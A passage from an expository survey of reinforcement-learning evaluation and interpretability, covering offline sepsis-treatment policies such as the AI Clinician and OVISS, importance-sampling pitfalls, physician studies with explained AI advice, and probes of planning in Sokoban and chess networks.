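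Ordinary Q-learning can produce badly wrong estimates from such data, because it assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if doctors hardly ever tried it. Suppose 1,000 patients in some state got a moderate dose of fluids and 85 percent survived, while two got a very large dose and both happened to survive. The large dose then has a Q-value of 100 and the moderate one 85. An agent that could try actions itself, as in a game, would try the large dose again and correct its estimate, but an agent that learns only from records can't. Q-learning also passes the inflated value back to every state that leads to this one.

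Sun and Tang use batch-constrained Q-learning, which first estimates how often doctors choose each action in each state and then ignores actions below a threshold. The resulting policy stays close to the treatments doctors use, but the threshold also excludes any good treatment that doctors rarely try.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under a new policy. The most common approach in this field, weighted importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight that depends on how well their treatment agrees with the policy. The weight of patient i multiplies one ratio for every time step:

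wᵢ = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got, and π_b(a | s) is the probability that doctors would choose it. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose doctors choose between a high and a low dose three times for each of 1,000 patients, and they choose the high dose 20 percent of the time. One new policy would choose it 30 percent of the time, and another 90 percent. In an evaluation of the second policy, each high dose a patient received multiplies that patient's statistical weight by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

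| Doses received | Patients | Weight, 30% policy | Weight, 90% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three high | 8 | 3.38 | 91.1 |
| Two high, one low | 96 | 1.97 | 2.53 |
| One high, two low | 384 | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| Three low | 512 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

For the 90 percent policy, the eight patients in the first row carry 73 percent of the total weight. If one of them had died instead of surviving, the estimate would drop by 9 points out of 100, compared with a third of a point for the 30 percent policy.

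Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². It is about 834 for the 30 percent policy and 15 for the 90 percent one, so the second estimate is about as reliable as one from 15 patients. The records provide less evidence about a policy the more it departs from what doctors did, which is a problem because the method is meant to improve on doctors' decisions.

Longer stays make the estimates worse. If a policy recommends only one dose at each step, and doctors choose that dose half the time, only one patient in 16,384 will have received the recommended dose at all 14 steps. Everyone else gets a weight of zero. To keep more patients in the calculation, Sun and Tang evaluate a mixture that follows the policy 90 percent of the time and the doctors' usual choices the other 10 percent. They also cap the weights. Both changes make the estimate steadier, but it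 then describes something closer to current practice than the learned policy is.

The probabilities π_b also have to be estimated, because a record contains the dose a doctor chose but not how likely the doctor was to choose it. Sun and Tang estimate them from what doctors did for the most similar patients. If a doctor acted on something that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked, the patients only seem similar and the weights are wrong.

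### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it with records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a teaching hospital in Boston and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. They used up to 72 hours of each stay, divided into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs and lab results. A clustering algorithm then grouped the steps into 750 states, each representing similar patients.

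The actions are 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival for 90 days earns a reward of 100, and death a penalty of 100. With so few states and actions, the researchers could count how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment and calculate the best policy from those counts, without a neural network. For instance, if 85 of 100 patients in a final state survive on one dose and 90 of 100 on another, the doses have values of 85 − 15 = 70 and 90 − 10 = 80. In earlier states, a dose's value is the average value of the states it tends to lead to.

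On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, but the policy recommended them 30 percent of the time. The policy's value, estimated by importance sampling, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

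These numbers seem too good. If we ignore discounting, a value of 56.9 means about 22 deaths per 100 patients, and 84.5 means about 8. Better dosing alone would have to prevent nearly two thirds of deaths, yet Komorowski and colleagues wrote that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality. The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the policy's is weak support, because patients who respond normally to treatment probably get more typical doses than patients who are deteriorating for unknown reasons.

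In a detailed 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues objected that a policy of never giving any drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most runs of the evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that importance sampling evaluates a no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

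The reply is convincing about that bias. But by its own account, the method can rate a dangerous policy highly because of which patients it counts. Patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice could also be unusual in other ways. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time. This rules out bizarre advice, but a treatment chosen 5 percent of the time is still rare enough to make the weights unstable.

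A second check simulated 2.5 million virtual patients based on the same counts. It predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent, and the actual rate was 22.5 percent. The virtual patients received the treatments that doctors usually choose, so the simulation shows that the model reproduces existing care but doesn't test whether it can predict the results of different care.

The AI Clinician's developers said in 2019 that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* had announced plans to trial it in UK hospitals, and the team was still evaluating it prospectively in 2023. Few such policies reach prospective testing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on records.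 Three tested a policy in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on past data alone.

### What the table of doses leaves out

The AI Clinician is unusually easy to inspect. Its policy is a table with 750 rows, each giving a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. Anyone can look up a patient's state, see the average measurements of patients in that state, and read the recommended doses. Because the model is built from counts, a researcher can also look up which states usually followed each dose. A table of Q-values would not show this.

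A doctor who asks why a dose is right wants to know whether it would help this patient. The table shows only that patients in this state who got the dose later did better than those who got other doses. The dose may have helped them, or their doctors may have chosen it because they were already improving. The counts and the resulting row in the table would be the same either way, so the doctor can't tell from them whether the dose would help.

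To show what the advice depends on, the researchers trained random forests to predict when doctors and the AI Clinician would give each drug, then ranked the variables by their importance to these predictions. They concluded that the policy relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, they agreed that this ranking does not explain the advice for an individual patient. The method also uses one hard-to-interpret model to explain another, and a policy that relies on sensible measurements can still recommend the wrong dose.

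### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. No randomized trial has established the best time to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide only whether to start vasopressin each hour.

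The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the rule with what doctors did in the outside hospitals. The last four rows give medians for patients when vasopressin started.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
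| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate in the blood (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would therefore give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients, and to patients who are less ill. Its reward, estimated by importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: 15 to 52). For the 628 California patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which shows how unstable such an estimate can be in a small group.

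Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared death rates directly, checking for every hour whether the doctor's action matched the rule and adjusting for differences in the patients' condition. When care matched the rule, the odds of death were 19 percent lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were 53 percent lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator did not change. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeds 4, were associated with more deaths than usual care.

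The odds ratio combines many partial matches between the treatment patients received and the treatment the rule recommended. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin at some point and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 got it in the recommended hour. An hour without vasopressin also counts as a match if the rule did not yet recommend it. Hardly anyone in the data followed the rule's treatment from start to finish, so the odds ratio does not compare patients treated by the rule with everyone else.

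#### What the reward counts

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival. The reward in OVISS uses fixed weights to combine death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, the organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Frequent rewards make learning easier because they provide feedback before the end of the stay, but someone has to decide how much an improvement in blood pressure should count relative to survival. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, points out that other sepsis studies have combined such measures using different weights.

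Vasopressin raises blood pressure, as norepinephrine does, so patients who get it tend to need less norepinephrine. If the norepinephrine component of the reward favors lower doses, as it presumably does, recommending vasopressin can increase the reward even for patients whose chance of survival the drug doesn't improve. That could partly explain why the policy recommends vasopressin for 87 percent of patients.

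When the researchers gave all the components equal weight and retrained the policy, the association with fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. None of these settings has an obviously correct value, so the main result is less secure than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

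#### What the Shapley values show

Kalimouttou and colleagues used Shapley values to find which measurements most influenced the rule's recommendations to start vasopressin. The top four were the time since shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. Doctors consider the same things, so the list may well reassure them.

A high ranking for the norepinephrine dose on the list could mean that the policy uses the dose as a sign of how ill the patient is, or that it chooses treatments to lower the dose. Reward bars, which show a separate Q-value for each type of reward, would be more useful here. They could show a doctor whether the predicted benefit of vasopressin is this patient's survival or mainly an improvement in the other numbers.

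#### What confounding leaves unsettled

The OVISS data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could be a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Teams that control the source quickly may also start vasopressin early, and their patients would then do better whether or not the drug helped. Kalimouttou and colleagues similarly suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

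They estimated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the result. Because deaths were common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.9, or R = 1.11 when inverted. The standard formula then gives

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A confounder that made both matching care and survival about 46 percent more likely could therefore account for the whole association. By the same formula, one that made both about 27 percent more likely would be enough to bring the confidence interval up to 1. The quality of care in an intensive care unit could plausibly have an effect of that size. When the researchers added details about the unit and hospital for one of the three outside data sets, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the interval just included 1.

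They also ran two tests in which they expected to find no effect. Matching the rule should not affect whether patients die in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours, and the analysis found no significant effect. A rule of always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began also showed no benefit. These results make a crude error in the analysis less likely, but they would look the same if the apparent benefit of following the learned rule came from more attentive care. Only a randomized trial could separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the people who give it, and the researchers call for one.

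### Readings taken after the treatment

Confounding comes from what the records leave out, but researchers can also introduce errors when they prepare the records for training. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps, a convention that comes from the AI Clinician. Many events can happen within one step, and combining them loses the order in which they happened.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 52 at 8:30, far below the usual target of 65. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure rises to 72 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:00. If the state and the action both come from the period between 8:00 and noon, the state contains the average pressure, 66, and the action is "give a vasopressor". In the training data, the doctor appears to have given the drug to someone with nearly normal blood pressure, because the state includes information from after the decision,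 including the drug's effect.

This can distort the policy's advice. A patient whose average stays at 52 for the whole period probably did not respond to the drug, so a policy could learn that vasopressors work well when the average is 66 and badly when it is 52. At the bedside at 9:00, the only reading available is 52, so the policy would treat a newly ill patient as one who has already failed to respond. Tang and colleagues examined this fault in *Off by a beat* (2025).

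Testing on new patients doesn't expose the fault if researchers prepare the test records in the same way. The test states then also contain readings from after each decision, so the policy gets the same hints it had in training. Separate test data help detect a policy that has memorized its training patients, but not a mistake that affects both sets equally, even if the test patients come from a different hospital.

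The usual correction, which Sun and Tang use, is to pair the measurements from one period with the treatment in the next, so that no state can include the result of its own action. But this creates another error. In the example, the vasopressor that the doctor started at 9:00 would be paired with readings from before 8:00, when the pressure may have been normal. The drop to 52 that prompted the drug would then appear to come after it. In patients receiving insulin, Frost and colleagues found that the correction reversed the order of events in more than 70 percent of the cases in which a doctor changed the dose after a glucose reading.

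To find out how much this matters, Frost and colleagues trained policies to give insulin to 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some animal tests. Policies trained on data with the original timing did better than the simulated clinician that produced the data. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than that clinician, and some scored up to 60 percent lower than the policies trained on the original timing.

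The researchers then estimated each policy's performance from the data alone, as they would have to in a hospital. For policies trained on the two-hour and four-hour steps, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times too high compared with the simulator results. With the original timing, the estimates were reasonably accurate. The simulator is simpler than a patient with sepsis, and its decision times were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the exact numbers may not apply to sepsis. However, 43 of the 50 studies in the review had similarly changed the timing of their data.

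Shorter steps are an obvious remedy, and Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the estimate of the doctors' behavior stayed fixed throughout training. But Sun and Tang compared the policies using off-policy evaluation, so their results could have the same kind of error that Frost and colleagues found.

### Could an explanation have revealed the fault?

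Probably none of the explanation methods in these studies would have revealed this problem. A Shapley value shows how much the policy relies on blood pressure, but the input has the same name whether it was measured before or after the treatment. A high ranking for blood pressure would be faithful to the policy, which really does rely on it, and would even look reassuring.

Even a readable policy might not help a doctor judge its advice. For example, the AI Clinician's table could recommend a vasopressor for a state with an average blood pressure of 66 mmHg. A doctor might find this odd, or might assume that the other 47 variables justified it. A decision tree copied from the policy would pose the same problem because it uses the same inputs.

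Showing doctors the training cases that most influenced a recommendation seems more promising. A doctor who looked up the original chart for such a case would see that the blood pressure rose after the drug was started. But the doctor would need the original times, because a display based on the prepared data would show only the misleading average.

Another approach is to change an input and check whether the policy's recommendation changes sensibly, much as researchers altered Atari games to test what agents relied on. Ren and Liao tested sepsis models this way and found one that lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the opposite of what guidelines recommend. Such a test can reveal the harm that misaligned data do to a policy, but not identify its cause. It would also miss a policy that responds in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

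The most direct check is for researchers to go through a few patients' records minute by minute and confirm that each state contains only what a doctor could have known at the time. This doesn't require explaining the model. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the AI Clinician had access to some lab results before doctors would have received them. They knew this from how hospitals work and could not have learned it from the policy itself.

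### Physicians who receive advice with explanations

People often expect explanations to protect patients by showing doctors the reasons behind bad advice so they can reject it. A group at Imperial College London that includes developers of the AI Clinician tested this on intensive care doctors.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, in which 86 doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor had 16 cases, the first four for practice. In some cases, doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription with each kind of extra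 information was from the average for the same patient without it.

| Extra information | Change in fluids (ml/hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation made no real difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who didn't. The average ratings were about 2 out of 5.

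The explanation may be part of the problem. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. That helps explain why the system put the patient in that state, but not why it recommends a particular dose for that state. Some doctors also said the listed variables made no physiological sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this type of explanation than against explanations in general. It also can't show whether the advice made the prescriptions better or worse, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

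The group's second experiment used advice that was clearly right or wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation on a screen. The researchers had made up all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were dangerous because the doses were extremely high or low.

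Physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's summary gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Without that help, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The nurse then tried to talk each physician out of their decision in one unsafe case, and two junior physicians accepted the dangerous dose.

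Each recommendation came with four explanations at once:

- how much higher its Q-value was than those of other doses;
- how it was predicted to change the patient's risk of death in the short term;
- the five most important variables;
- the three past cases that had influenced it most.

Physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often these physicians' gaze rested on each part of the room. It rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75 respectively, and nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

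Physicians paid about 25 percent more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the researchers calculated that 19 people were too few to establish whether a difference like this was real. The smaller difference therefore does not prove that physicians ignored the explanations when they needed them. Physicians may also look at an explanation without using it. The past cases drew the most attention for the space they took up, yet physicians rated them the least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall.

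Physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They may not have needed to, because an extreme dose is easy to recognize without more information. The experiments therefore show little about how physicians would respond to subtler errors. A policy trained on misaligned data could recommend doses that are only somewhat too high or too late, and an explanation of its advice would list the same sensible variables as an explanation of good advice.

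*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a finer measure of whether advice helps. Experts scored the possible combinations of doses on a grid, and the researchers recorded how often critical care physicians chose the best one. The paper can therefore compare physicians' choices with the result of always following the AI, and test whether advice also affects how physicians choose among treatments the AI never mentioned.

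## Planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

Saliency maps and Shapley values relate a policy's inputs to its outputs. Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes in between. They have done this to study whether a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban plans its moves in advance or follows learned habits.

### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The standard levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

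The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbors. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick.

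DRC agents learn by trial and error and are model-free, meaning they aren't given a model of the game to predict what a push would do. They still behave as if they plan. They do better at Sokoban than some agents that have an explicit model, and they solve more levels when given extra time before the first move. But behavior alone can't show whether they plan, because a large set of learned habits, such as never pushing a box into a corner, might produce the same moves.

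Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its next action accordingly. They looked for evidence of each of these three conditions in the network's internal activity.

### Reading a plan with linear probes

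A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity. For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has one of five values, which are up, down, left, right and never.

For each answer k, the probe computes a score

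score(k) = wₖ · g

where g contains the layer's 32 numbers for the square, and wₖ contains 32 weights learned from examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A probe for five answers has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be working out the route itself. To check this, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and those did far worse. Including the activity at the eight neighboring squares barely improved the original probes, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

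When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. The routes also changed as the network kept computing. In one level, the first route pushed a box into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does.

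They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks per game. The probes' predictions improved over those ticks. The plans probably improved too, because the agent solves more levels when it has this extra time. The better predictions alone could mean only that the network was settling on a route, good or bad, since a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the agent later does.

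### Making the agent take the longer route

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the network's activity at chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the probe's weight vector wₖ to the network's activations always raises the probe's score for answer k by wₖ · wₖ. It should change the agent's route only if the network uses the information the probe reads.

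The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

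| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the plans, because the researchers specified only the first direction of the long route and the agent worked out the rest. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe's weights succeeded in 56.2 percent of tests and random weights in 31.5 percent. Random weights may sometimes work because any disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. Their success rate also varied greatly between random sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

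Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to benefit more from extra time. This fits the planning explanation but is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### How the network builds a route

The probes show what the network represents but not how it computes a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC network trained on Sokoban. Each layer of this network holds 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. Many channels, which the researchers call path channels, store future moves in a single direction. In a "box right" channel, for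 example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start a route next to them. Others extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 6. The network first marks "right" on square 1 and on square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. The next extension marks squares 2 and 4, and the one after that marks square 3, which completes the route.

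Separate kernels let a route turn. They are weaker than the kernels that extend it in a straight line, so the route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these back along a blocked route, erasing it. In one level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued upwards and hit a dead end. Negative numbers then spread back from the dead end to the junction, and the network completed the route in another direction. When the researchers forced the numbers at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

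If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one direction wins. This happens only among channels for roughly the next ten steps. Other channels store later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

The agent usually takes the shortest route because the two ends of that route meet first. The network's path channels do not represent length. When the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in, it chose the longer one. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward per step, so an observer might conclude that it compares the lengths of the routes. That explanation would correctly predict most of the agent's ordinary moves, but it would not be faithful to how the network chooses them.

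### How much of the network this explains

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 as path channels, including 29 that combine several directions. Another 16 represent the next action or the positions of objects, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

To check the classification, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

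The path channels also control the agent better than probes do. When the researchers tried to make the agent take a different action, changing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that are correlated with the plan but don't affect it. A probe can therefore predict well without accurately showing what the network uses.

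The researchers also used their account of the network's planning to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, whereas the original network failed on those wider than 15.

The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found similar path channels and kernels in four other networks of the same design, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. However, this design makes the plans unusually easy to find, because the network is small and its memory has a place for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence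 of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

Bush and colleagues also had to guess which concepts the network might use before they could train a probe. They guessed well, but a network that planned using concepts nobody had thought of could have appeared not to plan at all.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

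Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to find out whether it looks ahead. The network has 109 million parameters and, like the Sokoban network, stores separate activity for each square.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that a different move was best. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activity at one square with that square's activity from the altered board, a method called activation patching. If this made Leela less likely to choose the correct move, the square contained information that Leela needed.

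One important square was the destination of the player's second move, made after the opponent's reply. Patching this square in one layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

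The researchers chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution, so the results don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly with the position. In some positions, it processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and it can consider several lines of play.

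The chess network Leela doesn't always play the right move, even when it has found it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were still present, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy.

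Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, but in 68 percent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move, one with no check or capture. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias the network toward safe play. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change corrected 519 answers and made 129 correct ones wrong. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 cases.

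### What a search program adds

In a full game, Leela's search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network gives each move a probability and estimates the outcome from each position the search reaches. In a simplified version of the usual rule, the program next explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimated outcome of the continuations explored so far, and P is the probability from the network. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the program has tried this move from it, and c controls how much the program explores. After the search, the program plays the move it tried most often.

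Suppose c is 1 and the network gives a quiet move a probability of 90 percent. The move's estimated outcome stays at 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An untried sacrifice starts with Q = 0. The program first tries the sacrifice after about 45 visits to the position if the network gives it a probability of 5 percent, or after about 570 visits if the probability is 1 percent. A network that gives a good move a low probability can therefore delay its discovery, but enough search can still find it.

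Sandmann and colleagues found that this happens with Leela. Given enough search, the engine solved the puzzles that the network alone got wrong, but it needed more search than it would have with the second-to-last layer's probabilities. On puzzles the network already solved, the last layer made the search more efficient.

The search program also records the continuations it explored, so a player can see which reply made a tempting move fail. A Q-value in a table contains no such record. But the search record doesn't explain the network's estimates of how good each position is. An explanation of the network alone may not apply to the engine's move either, because the search can override the network.

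### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that Leela is based on, learned chess without seeing any human games. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can find many human chess concepts in its network. Those probes look for concepts that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead uses AlphaZero's search to find concepts that nobody had specified.

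Researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. For each comparison, they looked for a small set of weights that, applied to the network's activity, scored the preferred continuation higher at every step. These weights represent a candidate concept that may explain why AlphaZero preferred that continuation.

The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not already learned the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. Second, the concept had to fit the network's activity better on AlphaZero's games than on human games. The first test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

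Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
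| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before and 47 percent after. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final test but chose a different one.

This suggests that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's activity, but not necessarily the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have only encouraged the players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero addressed a similar problem by also training it on unrelated positions, from which it learned much less. No grandmasters studied unrelated positions, so it's unclear whether they learned the concepts or got used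 to AlphaZero's style.

The method also doesn't explain the concepts in words. The players saw only positions and moves, and had to work out what the examples had in common. The researchers describe one concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, but they warn that such labels oversimplify.

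## Language models trained by reinforcement learning and combined with one another

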